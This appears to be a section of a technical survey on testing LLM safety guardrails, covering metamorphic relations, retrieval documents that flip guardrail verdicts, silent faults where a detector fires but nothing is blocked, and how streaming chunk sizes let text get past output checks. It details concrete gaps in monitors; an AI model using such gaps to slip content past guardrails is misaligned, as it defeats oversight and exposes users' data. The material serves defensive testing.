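The largest study of metamorphic testing on language models shows how far such results can be trusted, although it did not test safety. Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 metamorphic relations for programs that process language, including 11 for content moderation and 10 for detecting toxic text. They implemented 36 and applied them to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 on four tasks: answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things.

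*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), which describes the software behind the study, includes a test in which GPT-4o received a passage stating that glaciers form in an area called a cirque. When asked what features glaciers form, GPT-4o correctly answered "unknown", because the passage did not contain the answer. After the software added some spaces to the input, GPT-4o answered "cirque".

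The researchers ran 561,267 tests, each pairing a source input with its follow-up. On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of tests, though the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. The datasets had correct answers for the source inputs, so the researchers could compare metamorphic testing with ordinary testing against labels.

| | Model's original answer correct | Model's original answer wrong |
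|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

(The figures are rounded.) In the 11% of tests at the lower left, the original answer matched its label but the answer to the altered input broke the relation. Ordinary testing would have missed these violations. The paper's introduction describes them as 11% of failures, but they are 11% of all tests and about half of all violations.

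The 27% matters more for comparing execution modes. In these tests the model's original answer was wrong but the relation still held, usually because the model made a similar mistake on both inputs. The relations missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong original answers. Knight and Leveson found the same weakness in independently written programs, but here both answers came from a single model.

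Many of the violations were false alarms. The researchers examined more than 900 by hand and judged about 62% to be real faults. The false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. The most common cause of false alarms was a bad transformation. One relation introduced a misspelling that shouldn't have affected the answer, but it turned "capital" in "What is the capital of Chile?" into "apitpul", which a reader might not recognise.

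Other false alarms arose when the software compared the answers. For example, it didn't always recognise that two differently worded replies both meant "unknown". None of these occurred when the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, a task where it had to choose one of three fixed answers. A test that compares only whether a safety layer delivered, masked or blocked a response has the same advantage if the tester can read the outcome from a log. If the tester has to decide whether a free-text reply counts as a refusal, the comparison becomes unreliable.

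Cho and colleagues also reran 99,099 failing tests nine more times. In 62% of these tests, the models violated the relation in at least six of the ten runs, and in 28% they violated it in all ten. The researchers concluded that random variation was not a major concern. But more than a third of the failures occurred in half of the runs or fewer, so a single failure is weak evidence about any particular input.

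Repeating the tests also did little to filter out false alarms. Of those caused by a bad transformation, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of real faults. If the altered question means something different from the original, the model will keep answering it differently.

### Relations aimed at safety

Several recent studies have applied metamorphic relations to safety. One natural relation is that translating a request should not change whether a model complies. Dong, Wang and colleagues used a relation of this kind to compare the safety and quality of models' responses to the same task in different languages. Xing and colleagues published LLMSafetyChoice, a multilingual set of tests, in 2026. It includes seven relations for checking whether a model's safety behaviour stays consistent when a prompt changes in controlled ways, according to *Specification-Based Testing of Large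 Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026).

Average results can hide changes in individual outcomes. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared models' responses to standard harmful prompts with their responses to reworded and translated versions. The average refusal rate stayed between 75% and 82%, but in a typical comparison 26 prompts changed from safe to unsafe or the reverse, and many of these changes cancelled out. Only 6 of 20 comparisons showed a statistically significant shift, most towards safer behaviour. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with prompts translated into Chinese, where 24 prompts became unsafe and 2 became safe.

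#### Adding a harmless document

Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up documents related to a user's request and adds them to the prompt. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects guardrails in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*. Their metamorphic relation is that adding a harmless document should not change the guardrail's verdict. For a guardrail *g*, the flip rate is the share of requests *x* for which *g*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*′), where *x*′ is the same request with documents added. Calculating it does not require labeled requests.

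The researchers collected 6,795 harmful requests and added five passages from Wikipedia to each. They tested five models as guardrails: three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which are general-purpose models that they prompted to classify text. When the guardrails checked inputs, the added passages changed their verdicts on 10.9% of requests on average, with individual rates from 3% to 24%. All the requests were harmful, so the right verdict was known, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong.

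The test of output checks was a replay test. It kept each answer fixed and changed only whether the guardrail received the documents along with the request. The verdict flipped in 8.4% of cases. Of 150 flips labelled by hand, 64% were for the worse. The guardrails ran at temperature zero, which reduces random variation without removing it, so chance may account for some of the flips.

A single document was enough to cause most of the effect, and randomly chosen passages also caused flips. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, the input guardrails flipped their verdicts about 14% of the time, mostly from wrong to right. This suggests that encyclopedia text pushes guardrails towards a verdict of "safe", which makes them more accurate on harmless requests but less accurate on harmful ones.

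Two attempted fixes had little effect. Making the larger gpt-oss model reason for longer lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points for inputs and 1.5 for outputs. Instructing the guardrails to ignore the documents reduced flips in several cases, but for four of the five input guardrails it raised the proportion of flips that went from right to wrong.

These results suggest how two routes through one product could disagree. If one route checks the user's original request and another checks the prompt after the product has added documents, the same classifier will sometimes give different verdicts. The fault would then be in where the product places the check, even though it would look like a change in the classifier's judgement.

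#### Changing only the permission

A guardrail that always gives the same answer, such as one that blocks everything, satisfies every equality relation. To catch it, a tester needs pairs of inputs that should produce different outcomes.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds such pairs for AI agents, which are models that take actions for a user, such as issuing refunds or changing records. Each of its 50 scenarios fixes one operation in every detail and places it in four contexts that differ only in the evidence of permission. The operation is authorized in two of the contexts and forbidden in the other two. For example, a refund might be allowed under an active delegation but forbidden once that delegation has been revoked. A guardrail that always allows or always blocks therefore gets exactly half of the contexts wrong. Three security specialists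 independently labelled all 200 contexts and agreed unanimously on 186.

The researchers reserved 40 scenarios, with 160 contexts, for the main test. Two of the eight guardrail configurations made no errors: Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B with extended reasoning, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Qwen3Guard, which sorts text into fixed categories of harmful content, was included as a control. It allowed every authorized operation but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones, which shows that recognising harmful content is a different skill from checking permission.

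Another part of the study comes close to comparing execution modes. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, reviewed each operation and reported its reasoning in a structured form. A second test kept the same prompt and changed only the configuration, using software that forced the output into a valid format. In a run at temperature zero, both versions blocked all 80 forbidden operations, but the first allowed only 10 of the 80 authorized ones, while the second allowed 71.

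The first version produced many reviews that the surrounding program could not read, and the program blocked the operation whenever that happened. Of its 80 apparently correct blocks, 58 came from unreadable reviews and 22 from decisions to deny. Comparing the two versions on forbidden operations alone would have shown no difference. The fault appeared only on requests that the guardrail should have allowed, so a test of two modes needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

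Jing and colleagues also tracked how decisions on individual requests changed when the prompt asked for the fixed-format review instead of a simple decision. In five of six runs, the guardrail began to allow some authorized requests and stopped allowing others. The net change ranged from 3 fewer allowed requests to 27 more, and only the increase of 27 was statistically significant. These runs used a temperature of 0.7, so random variation probably explains some of the individual changes. The switch also altered the prompt, so this comparison is less clean than the one that changed only the output format.

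### When the relation is wrong

A violated relation is evidence of a fault only if a correct system would have satisfied it. That is certain for squaring, but relations for ordinary language depend on judgements about meaning, which can be wrong even for simple changes. Zheng and colleagues, for example, suggest that changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" should not change a sentiment label. That seems right if the only labels are positive, neutral and negative. But if the program gives a score, "excellent" ought to score higher, so a correct program would violate the relation.

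Safety relations are especially prone to this problem because small changes in wording can change what a request is for. Adding a sentence that attributes a threat to a character in a novel may turn it into something a filter should allow. A paraphrase of a dangerous question can lose the detail that made it dangerous. When Moshood and colleagues automatically altered harmful prompts, software flagged 312 apparent changes from refusal to compliance, but human reviewers confirmed only 19 as cases where the prompt was still harmful and the model had complied.

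Researchers can check a sample of the altered inputs by hand. In the study of text filters, two annotators rated 1,100 altered messages and gave them an average toxicity score of 4.51 out of 5. This suggests that the set as a whole stayed toxic, but an average can't show whether a particular message that got past the filter was still toxic. Wang and colleagues had the same concern about their audio clips and also asked people to check them.

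Changing the execution mode avoids the problem because the tester doesn't paraphrase or translate the request. The input relation is that the two requests are identical, character for character, which a computer can verify. A flip therefore cannot be due to a change in the request's meaning. This removes the most common source of false alarms that Cho and colleagues found.

The requests must stay identical until they reach the part of the system under test. If a gateway masks an e-mail address on only one route, the requests will differ before they get there. That may be a fault worth finding, but attributing it to the model would be a mistake.

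The output relation still needs a justification. A product that streams text before checking it cannot guarantee that users will see the same words in both modes, so a relation that requires identical delivered text would fail even if the product worked as designed. Requiring the same final verdict might be reasonable if the product's policy calls for it. A mode-changing relation can therefore be wrong, but the product's documentation or owner may be able to settle a dispute about what the product should do. Disputes about whether two sentences mean the same thing are often harder to resolve.

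Because the test leaves the request unchanged, it cannot reveal which disguises get past a classifier that both modes share. Tests that change the text can reveal them, and have done so with filters from Google, Baidu and Huawei.

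## Faults between a detector and the block it should trigger

A guardrail can fail even when its detector works. The forbidden text may bypass the detector, or the detector may find the text but pass the result to code that does nothing with it. Liao (2026) calls both problems "monitor-validity failures" in the paper *Monitor-Validity Failures*.

A better classifier would not fix such a fault. The fault is also hard to notice, because the guardrail is still in the configuration and the logs may show that it ran. Comparing execution modes can expose the fault if the faulty code runs in only one of them.

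### A match that blocked nothing

Liao's leading example comes from NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit. The toolkit includes a detector that uses regular expressions, or regexes, which are patterns for matching text. NVIDIA suggests using it to catch text such as Social Security numbers in prompts, answers and retrieved documents.

The detector returns a record with three fields, which NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.regex.actions* lists as `is_match` (true or false), the text it checked, and the patterns that matched. The rest of the toolkit needed a single answer, block or allow, so a short function called an output mapping converted each detector's result. Each detector could supply its own mapping. If it had none, the toolkit used the fallback rules in NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.actions.output_mapping*, which treated "true" as allowed and "false" as blocked, blocked any number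 below 0.5, and allowed every other kind of result.

The regex detector had no mapping to turn a match into a block, and its record was neither a number nor a plain true or false, so the toolkit allowed the text whatever the record contained. When Liao ran a text that matched a forbidden pattern, the detector returned `is_match=true`, but the toolkit let the text through. The repaired version had the mapping and blocked the same text.

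The fallback could also reverse a verdict. Some detectors return "true" when they find something wrong, and without a mapping the toolkit would have treated that as permission. NVIDIA removed output mappings in version 0.24.0, according to its *Release Notes*. Built-in detectors now return an explicit allow, block or transform, where "transform" replaces the text with a cleaned version. However, NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes* states that the toolkit does not apply transforms to streamed output. Given the same detector result, the toolkit could therefore mask the e-mail address in the bank customer's complete summary but leave it readable in the streamed one.

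### Canary contracts

A public repair makes it possible to compare the software's parent revision, which still has the fault, with its fixed revision. Liao ran the same test on both. The test uses a canary, a harmless marker that the guardrail should catch, such as a made-up password or the name of a forbidden tool. Liao calls the full specification of the test, which has five fields, a canary contract.

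| Field | Purpose | In the regex case |
|---|---|---|
| Version pair | Identifies the revisions before and after the repair | NeMo without and with the regex mapping |
| Boundary | States what the guardrail was meant to control, which rules out new features and abandoned policies | Output that matches a forbidden pattern |
| Canary | Puts the marker only in the part of the software that changed | Text that forces a positive match |
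| Visibility oracle | Checks whether the evidence reached the guardrail | The detector reports a match |
| Decision oracle | Checks whether the intended action followed | Only the fixed revision blocks the text |

The position of the canary matters more than its wording. If the canary also appears in a field that the guardrail already reads, the guardrail will catch it there and both revisions will pass the test. An ordinary jailbreak prompt, written to trick a model into breaking its rules, can hide the fault the same way if the test puts it in every field.

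Canary contracts are a form of differential testing that compares two versions of one program. The same method can compare two execution modes, but the tester starts with less information. Liao could tell from the repair which version was right and roughly where to put the canary, whereas someone comparing a streamed answer with a complete one knows neither at the start.

Liao counted a case only if it met six conditions:

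1. Liao could identify both the parent and the fixed revision.
2. There was evidence that the guardrail was meant to cover the affected part of the software or an equivalent part.
3. The canary was deterministic and appeared only in the part that changed.
4. The guardrail's code ran in the parent revision.
5. The parent revision missed the canary or failed to act on it.
6. The fixed revision corrected that same failure.

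Condition 2 leaves the most room for judgement, since a developer may have left something unguarded on purpose. The main evidence was an existing test or test fixture in eight of the cases Liao accepted, a discussion among developers in five, documentation or configuration in four, and the guardrail's behaviour on equivalent content in one. Liao excluded parent revisions that crashed or failed closed, because those failures are not silent. Liao also excluded changes that developers had proposed but never adopted.

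### Eighteen confirmed cases

Liao collected candidates from issue discussions, code histories and searches. One search produced 195 references to promising issues and pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), and Liao pursued nine new candidates from these. The other candidates came from elsewhere, so the final total divided by 195 is not a success rate.

There were 18 confirmed cases in 11 groups of related projects. LiteLLM, a gateway, had four and Promptfoo, a testing tool, had three. NeMo Guardrails and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel had two each, and seven other projects had one each. Twelve cases were in Python and the rest were in TypeScript, Java and C#. For all but one case, Liao ran the project's own framework or module code. The remaining test isolated the changed logic and used stand-ins for unrelated parts.

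Fourteen of the cases reached what Liao calls an enforcement boundary, where the software blocks, rewrites or interrupts something. In five, the parent revision let through content that the fixed revision blocked, filtered or rewrote. In three, a tool kept running after it should have stopped or been referred to a person for approval. In the other six, a configured check, limit or policy update did not take effect. The remaining four cases had weaker consequences. In three of these, evidence did not reach a verifier or a safety prompt, and in one it did not reach a monitoring channel.

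In these cases, Liao compared a faulty version with a repaired one and did not establish that any earlier version had been sound, so the cases do not show that software updates broke guardrails that used to work. In nine cases, the guardrail should already have covered the affected content. In eight, developers had added support for a new kind of content and the existing policy did not yet cover it. Liao put one case in neither group.

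Liao also tested whether simpler checks would catch the fault in five of the cases. Ordinary functional tests passed in all five despite the fault. Checking only whether the evidence reached the guardrail missed the NeMo regex case and one in Haystack, a framework for building AI applications, because the evidence arrived but the action didn't follow. The full contract had an unfair advantage in this comparison, since Liao had used it to confirm the cases. The two misses still show that a log entry recording a detection does not prove that anything was blocked.

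To make the trial fairer, Liao fixed the rules before reviewing 300 recently closed pull requests, 186 of them merged. A keyword search found 27 candidates. Liao confirmed one new case, excluded 23 and was still trying to reproduce three. Liao confirmed no cases in a separate random batch of 55 merged pull requests.

Even the trial with fixed rules covered only changes that developers had already written. Liao selected the original 18 from known repairs, favouring those that were feasible to reproduce and gave the same result every time. The study therefore cannot show how common these faults are, and it excludes any that nobody has noticed. It also cannot show how many a tester would find by sending canaries through a product with no known bug, as most people comparing execution modes would be doing.

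### Which faults differ between modes

Liao sorted the cases into four families, according to the first broken link between the evidence and the decision.

| Family | What the guardrail's code takes for granted | Cases | Cases the guardrail should already have covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | The evidence is in the object that the guardrail reads | 5 | 2 |
| Adapter | A positive result leads to an action | 5 | 4 |
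| Authority | The guardrail reads the field that controls what happens | 4 | 3 |
| Surface | All the content is in place when the guardrail runs | 4 | 0 |

#### Carrier faults

Invariant, which checks an AI agent's actions against a policy, detected a forbidden tool call nested inside a message. But it kept only violations marked as pending and had marked only the outer message, so it discarded the violation. Comparing two modes would expose this fault only if they packaged tool calls differently.

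NeMo Guardrails had a similar fault that did depend on whether the answer was streamed. Pouyanpi (2026), in *test(recorded): add rails library coverage (5/5)*, recorded the requests that the toolkit sent to a content safety model during tests. The request contained the user's message, "hello", when the answer was complete, but the whole data record around that message, including the brackets and field names, when the answer was streamed. An automated code reviewer pointed out the difference between the recordings, and Pouyanpi, one of the toolkit's developers, agreed that it was "a real bug".

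In this case, comparing modes revealed a fault in a safety layer, though the reviewer compared the classifier's inputs, not the product's outputs. The tests had passed because the testing software replayed the classifier's recorded verdict regardless of what the request contained. Anyone who tests with a model's recorded answers should therefore also run the classifier live. Pouyanpi did not measure whether the malformed request changed any verdicts, and often it may not have.

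#### Adapter faults

Comparing streamed and complete answers would have caught the missing regex mapping only if one of the two modes did not use output mappings. A changelog kept by Safety, a company that scans Python packages for vulnerabilities, shows that NeMo introduced the mappings in version 0.12.0, the same release that added output checks for streams. This suggests that they may have served mainly the streaming code. If the code for complete answers read `is_match` directly, it would have blocked text that the streaming code let through. If it also relied on the mapping, both modes would have let the text through.

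Besides streaming, parallel execution is another setting worth varying. NeMo can run several guardrails at once, and version 0.18.0, released in November 2025, included two fixes to that mode. According to GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails* (2026), they ensured that the toolkit set its "stop" flag when a guardrail found a violation or raised an exception. Comparing parallel and sequential runs of the same guardrails would probably have exposed the missing flag, if the sequential code set it correctly.

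Other adapter faults are likely to affect every mode. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.21.0 describe a fix to an integration with another company's guardrails. The code that made the decision looked for a field named `valid`, which the integration's result did not contain. Every mode that used that code would have had the same problem.

LiteLLM had a shared fault of this kind in its connection to Amazon Bedrock. Bedrock's guardrails can apply different rules to prompts and answers, such as masking names only in answers. In *fix(bedrock_guardrails): use Bedrock OUTPUT source for apply_guardrail when scanning model responses*, shivamrawat1 explains that one LiteLLM function labelled everything it sent to Bedrock as input, including the model's answers. Rules meant only for answers could fail to run. Two modes that both called this function would agree, so the tester would have no reason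 to check the label.

#### Authority faults

Sometimes a framework stores two descriptions of the same event. For example, an agent's message might contain a harmless sentence while a structured field names a forbidden tool. If the guardrail checks the sentence and the framework acts on the field, the tool runs. The canary for this fault has to make the two descriptions disagree, because if they agree, a guardrail that reads the wrong one will still reach the right verdict.

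Comparing two modes would expose the fault only if the guardrail read the structured field in one mode and the sentence in the other. That could plausibly happen with streaming, where the software has to assemble a tool call from fragments.

#### Surface faults

These faults occur when a framework begins to accept or produce content in a new form. Liao describes a guardrail that reads only a request's `messages` field, although the framework also accepts text in a field called `input`. When the text is in `input`, the guardrail runs but has nothing to check. A tester could find this fault by sending the same text in both formats. Comparing streamed and complete answers to requests in the newer format would not reveal the fault, because the guardrail would miss the text both times.

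A guardrail can miss an answer because it is streamed. Netresearch, a software company, makes an extension that connects language models to TYPO3, a system for managing websites. Its *ADR-086* (2026) records that the extension's guardrails checked every complete answer but never ran on streamed ones. A single canary sent in both modes would have revealed the gap. Netresearch's fix checks at most the first 50,000 bytes of a stream after it ends and logs any violation. The user already has the text by then, so the same canary would still produce different outcomes in the two modes. *ADR-086* describes this as a deliberate choice and leaves live protection of streams for later.

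A test can miss a fault if its canary is in the wrong part of the stream. In *fix* (2026), nac7 describes how NeMo was meant to insert each chunk of a streamed answer into a guardrail's settings before checking it. Instead, the code replaced the placeholder with the first chunk's text, so the guardrail received that text for every later chunk. The fault affected eight kinds of guardrail, including the regex detector. The streamed and complete modes could both have blocked an answer with a canary in the first chunk, while a later canary would have got through only in the stream. The altered settings also belonged to the toolkit's loaded configuration, so the old text may have carried over into checks on later answers, in which case the order of the tests would have affected their results.

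### When the complete response is the unguarded one

It is tempting to treat the complete-response mode as the reference, but a fault in LiteLLM shows why this can be a mistake.

LiteLLM has separate functions for checking streamed and complete answers. *Support post-call guards for stream and non-stream responses* (Bin, 2025) added one of each for a guardrail from the security company Aim. Administrators can also attach a guardrail to a model, which should apply it to every request sent to that model. Before running any guardrail, LiteLLM looks for its name in the data that accompanies the request.

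As michelligabriele explains in *fix(proxy): model-level guardrails not executing for non-streaming post_call* (2026), the function for streamed answers first copied the names of the model's guardrails into that data, but the function for complete answers did not. For complete answers, LiteLLM therefore found no matching name and silently skipped the guardrail. If the bank had attached an e-mail filter to its model, the filter would have run on streamed answers but not on complete ones.

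Pull request 23774 fixed the fault by adding five lines that copied the missing step from the streaming function. LiteLLM merged it, along with ten new tests, on 18 March 2026. An earlier fix for the same user complaint had covered only the checks that run before the model is called. The release notes for LiteLLM's *v1.87.4* list another correction to those same checks, so this part of the program evidently took several attempts to get right.

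The stream would have blocked the canary and the complete response would have delivered it. A tester who assumed that the complete response was correct would have wrongly blamed the stream, whose check could have looked overcautious. The fault appeared only when the guardrail was named in the model's settings and nowhere else. If the request itself named the guardrail, LiteLLM still ran it on complete responses, so a tester would have seen both modes work.

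Blocked streams can be hard to recognise too. A bug report to LiteLLM describes streams that ended abruptly, with no error message, when a Bedrock guardrail blocked the answer. To the user, this would look much like a lost connection. Without the gateway's log, a tester might discard a correct block as a network failure.

Some faults leave both modes unguarded. In March 2026, ajv009 reported one in the AI module for Drupal, another system for managing websites. The function that should have checked answers returned "pass" every time (ajv009, *RegexpGuardrail::processOutput() unconditionally returns a PassResult without ever running the configured regex pattern*, 2026). A ready-made privacy configuration used this guardrail to look for e-mail addresses, phone numbers, and credit card and bank account numbers in both prompts and answers, but only the checks on prompts worked.

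Putting the same e-mail address in a prompt and then in an answer would have exposed the fault, because the guardrail stopped it in the prompt but let it through in the answer. A canary in the answer alone would also have been enough, since the tester would know that the guardrail should stop it. Comparing streamed and complete answers would have missed the fault, because both would have passed.

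## Streamed, complete and bulk responses under the same guardrail

Most of the faults described so far came from code that did something its developers didn't intend. A guardrail can also treat streamed, complete and bulk responses differently while working as documented, because it checks different text at different times. Testers who don't know about these designed differences before they compare modes will spend their time rediscovering them.

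### How a guardrail checks a stream

A guardrail can check a complete answer once, but it usually has to check a streamed answer several times while the answer is unfinished. The developer chooses how much text each check covers and whether the user gets that text before or after the check. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes four settings for NeMo Guardrails.

| Setting | Default | Meaning |
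|---|---|---|
| `enabled` | Off | Allows streaming when there are output checks |
| `chunk_size` | 200 | Number of new tokens in each check |
| `context_size` | 50 | Number of tokens from the previous chunk that the next check covers again |
| `stream_first` | On | Sends each chunk to the user before checking it |

If a developer has set up output checks but left `enabled` off, a request for a stream produces an error. With it on, the toolkit works as follows:

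1. It collects tokens until it has a chunk of 200.
2. It sends the chunk to the user and then runs the output checks. If the developer has turned `stream_first` off, it runs the checks first and sends the chunk only if they pass.
3. It keeps the last 50 tokens and puts them in front of the next chunk for checking. The second check therefore covers tokens 151 to 400, though the user receives only tokens 201 to 400 at that stage.
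4. If a check blocks a chunk, the toolkit sends an error message and ends the stream.
5. When the model finishes, the toolkit processes whatever text is left as a final, shorter chunk.

Ending the stream does not take back text that the user already has. NVIDIA's developer guide *Stream Smarter and Safer* acknowledges this and makes the calling application responsible for handling it. The application could delete the text from the screen, but the user may have read it by then. The guide also describes tokens reaching the user as the model generates them, not in chunks of 200. In either case, the first check starts only after 200 tokens have gone out.

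Carrying 50 tokens over is a compromise between providing context and limiting repeated processing. Guardrails AI, which makes another toolkit, used to recheck the whole answer each time a new piece arrived. *How we rewrote LLM Streaming to deal with validation failures* (Chen, 2024) explains that if an answer arrived in pieces A, B and C, the software checked A, then AB, then ABC. For *n* pieces of equal length, this means processing *n*(*n* + 1)/2 pieces of text instead of *n*, or 55 instead of 10 for a ten-piece answer. The company changed the design so that each check waits for the context it needs. A check for personal information may need only a sentence, while a check for politeness may need more to recognise sarcasm.

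### How much can get past the NeMo defaults

The documented settings are enough to calculate how much output a user can receive before a check runs and how long a forbidden phrase can be before chunking splits it.

Let *c* be the chunk size and *k* the context size. With `stream_first` on, the user receives the first *c* tokens (200 by default) before the first check. A model that writes 40 tokens a second takes five seconds to produce 200. The bank customer's payment summary would probably be shorter than 200 tokens, so the customer would have the entire answer, including the other customer's e-mail address, before any output check ran. If a violation occurs later in a long answer, the user receives both the violation and the rest of its chunk, up to 199 more tokens.

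Now suppose a forbidden phrase of *L* tokens straddles the boundary between two chunks, with *a* tokens before the boundary. The earlier check misses the end of the phrase. The later check covers the last *k* tokens before the boundary, so it includes the beginning of the phrase only if *a* ≤ *k*. At least one token must come after the boundary, so *a* can be as large as *L* − 1. The phrase is therefore certain to fit within one check, wherever it falls, only if

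*L* ≤ *k* + 1

With the default context of 50 tokens, the longest phrase guaranteed to fit within one check is 51 tokens. If a 52-token phrase has 51 tokens before the boundary, one check misses its last token and the next misses its first. Longer phrases, up to *c* + *k* (250) tokens, can still fit if they start in the right place. For a phrase of *L* tokens, where *L* is between 52 and 201, no check covers the whole phrase at (*L* − 51)/200 of the possible starting positions. For a 100-token phrase, this is about a quarter of them.

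NVIDIA also suggests a configuration for low delay and one for maximum safety, and the same rules apply to them.

| Configuration | Chunk and context | Tokens sent before the first check | Longest phrase certain to fit in one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 200 and 50 | 200 | 51 tokens |
| Low delay | 50 and 20 | 50 | 21 tokens |
| Maximum safety, with `stream_first` off | 300 and 75 | 0 | 76 tokens |

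An e-mail address or card number fits within any of these limits. A copied song lyric or a set of instructions may be too long, though a classifier could still recognise part of it. The low-delay configuration exposes less text before the first check than the default, but is more likely to split a long passage.

Turning `stream_first` off does not completely prevent exposure either. NVIDIA states that in this mode "the user never sees blocked content", which is true of the chunk that fails the check. But if a card number is split across two chunks, its first digits may pass the check and be sent with the earlier chunk. The next check would cover the whole number and block the rest.

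These figures also assume that the toolkit counts tokens, but according to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.rails.llm.buffer*, the code counts the pieces of text that arrive from the model. If a provider puts several tokens in each piece, 200 pieces will contain more than 200 tokens, and every figure above will grow. A tester can find the real boundaries by moving a canary through a long recorded answer and noting how much text comes out before the guardrail blocks the response.

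### What other products do with a stream

The products differ in how much output they release before a check and in what they can do afterwards. Bedrock's default mode is synchronous, but AWS also documents an asynchronous mode that sends chunks immediately and scans them in the background. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* describes how the LiteLLM gateway applies Amazon's guardrails to models from any provider. Cisco AI Defense documents a gateway that changes the type of check partway through.

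| Product and mode | What the user has when the output check runs | What happens after a violation |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails, default | The chunk under check and everything before it | An error message ends the stream |
| Amazon Bedrock, synchronous (default) | Only chunks that have passed | Bedrock can block or mask the text |
| Amazon Bedrock, asynchronous | Possibly the text under check | Bedrock blocks later chunks but cannot mask sensitive information |
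| OpenAI Guardrails, with streaming on | Possibly the text under check | Violating text may already have appeared |
| Portkey | The whole answer | Portkey reports the result and takes no action |
| LiteLLM with a Bedrock guardrail, default | Nothing | LiteLLM blocks the whole answer |
| LiteLLM with a Bedrock guardrail, audit mode | The whole answer | LiteLLM ends the stream with a block message and logs the result |
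| Cisco's gateway, when set to block | Nothing at the first pattern check, possibly some unchecked text at later ones, and the whole answer at the final inspection | A block message ends the stream if a pattern matches |

Bedrock's asynchronous mode does not mask text. If the bank's guardrail masks e-mail addresses instead of blocking them, a customer would see {EMAIL} in a complete answer or a synchronous stream, but an asynchronous stream would leave the address unmasked.

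By default, LiteLLM holds back a streamed answer until the full text has passed one scan, then delivers it all at once, which removes most of the benefit of streaming. Developers who want text to appear sooner can turn this off. LiteLLM then pauses the stream at every fifth chunk to scan the accumulated text. Developers can avoid these pauses by running the scans in the background or choosing a single scan at the end.

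Cisco's gateway holds back the first 1,024 bytes and checks them for known patterns. It repeats the check each time at least 500 more characters have arrived, so text that arrives between checks can reach the user unchecked. A judging model can inspect the text only before or after generation, because Cisco AI Defense considers it too slow to run on every chunk. The gateway inspects the whole answer once the stream has finished, so if a violation matches no known pattern, the gateway can find it only after sending the text. However, it holds back tool calls until they pass inspection.

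Portkey's checks read the finished answer in both modes, so their verdicts should match even though the resulting actions differ. A difference in verdicts would be much more interesting to a tester than a difference in delivered text, which Portkey already documents. Portkey leaves the verdicts out of the stream by default to stay compatible with OpenAI's format, so a tester has to change a request header to receive them. Otherwise, a stream that failed its check looks the same as one that passed.

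Products signal a block in different ways. NeMo sends an error object, while Cisco's gateway sends a message in the provider's normal format. LiteLLM normally returns an error when it blocks a complete answer, but developers can configure it to return a successful response containing the refusal message. A test program that recognises only one of these forms will count some blocks as delivered answers.

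### Bulk jobs

In a bulk job, no user is waiting for the answer, so there is little reason to release text before checking it, but there is a risk that the text is never checked.

In the AWS tutorial reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, the guardrail runs only after the bulk job has finished and written its results to a storage bucket. The guardrail checks the whole text, as it would in complete-response mode, so it should give the same result if the configuration is the same. But any person or program that reads the bucket before the guardrail runs gets unchecked answers.

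AWS also does not allow structured output in bulk jobs, so a customer cannot force the model to answer in a fixed format. If the customer's guardrail uses a language model as a judge and the judge also runs in bulk, it might block many more harmless answers than it does on individual requests, even if it works well there. Jing and colleagues' reviewing model, for example, wrongly blocked most authorized operations until the researchers forced it to produce a valid format.

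The examples for OpenAI's guardrail library attach the checks to individual calls. A customer who sends a file to OpenAI's Batch API would probably have to run the checks separately, as in the AWS tutorial. A canary in one record of the file would show whether the checks were run.

### Why an unfinished answer can get a different verdict

A classifier can judge a prefix (the part of an answer written so far) differently from the finished answer because the missing words can change the meaning. *FreoStream* gives the example of an answer that contains the phrase "how to overdose". A streaming guardrail may block it at "overdose", even though the rest of the answer is about preventing overdoses. A streaming guardrail can also miss a harmful answer when each part looks harmless and only the whole reveals its purpose.

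Repeated checking adds a second reason. Suppose *g* is 1 when a classifier judges text unsafe and 0 when it judges it safe. For a request *x* and an answer of *T* tokens, the verdicts in the two modes are:

complete: *C* = *g*(*x*, *y*₁ … *y*_T)

streamed: *S* = the largest value of *g*(*x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ) over all the points *t* at which a check runs

*NExT-Guard* (2026) uses this rule to evaluate streaming guardrails, counting an answer as unsafe if the guardrail triggers at any time. If the classifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, checks all the text so far each time and runs a last check on the finished answer, then *S* is never smaller than *C*. The stream may block an answer that complete-response mode delivers, but the reverse should not happen. Testers can use this as a metamorphic relation for products that meet these conditions. NeMo's later checks cover at most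 250 tokens by default, so either mode may block an answer that the other delivers without there being a fault.

Each check is also another chance for a false alarm. If each one had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging a safe answer, 16 checks would flag about 15% of safe answers. Successive prefixes share most of their text, so real checks are not independent, and the increase should usually be smaller.

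*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often guard models built for complete text flag a safe answer at some point when they receive it one sentence at a time. On StreamSafe, the paper's own benchmark, the rate was 45% for both Qwen3Guard-Gen and WildGuard and 59% for Llama Guard 3. On four other benchmarks, the same models' rates ranged from 5% to 26%. The StreamSafe answers include written reasoning, in which a model may discuss a danger before deciding to avoid it.

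The same three models did well on complete StreamSafe answers, with F1 scores between 91.8 and 95.4 out of 100. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision, the share of flagged answers that are unsafe, and *R* is recall, the share of unsafe answers that the model flags. F1 depends on the mix of safe and unsafe answers, so it can't be compared directly with a false-alarm rate. Still, a good score on complete answers doesn't guarantee that a classifier will behave well on a stream.

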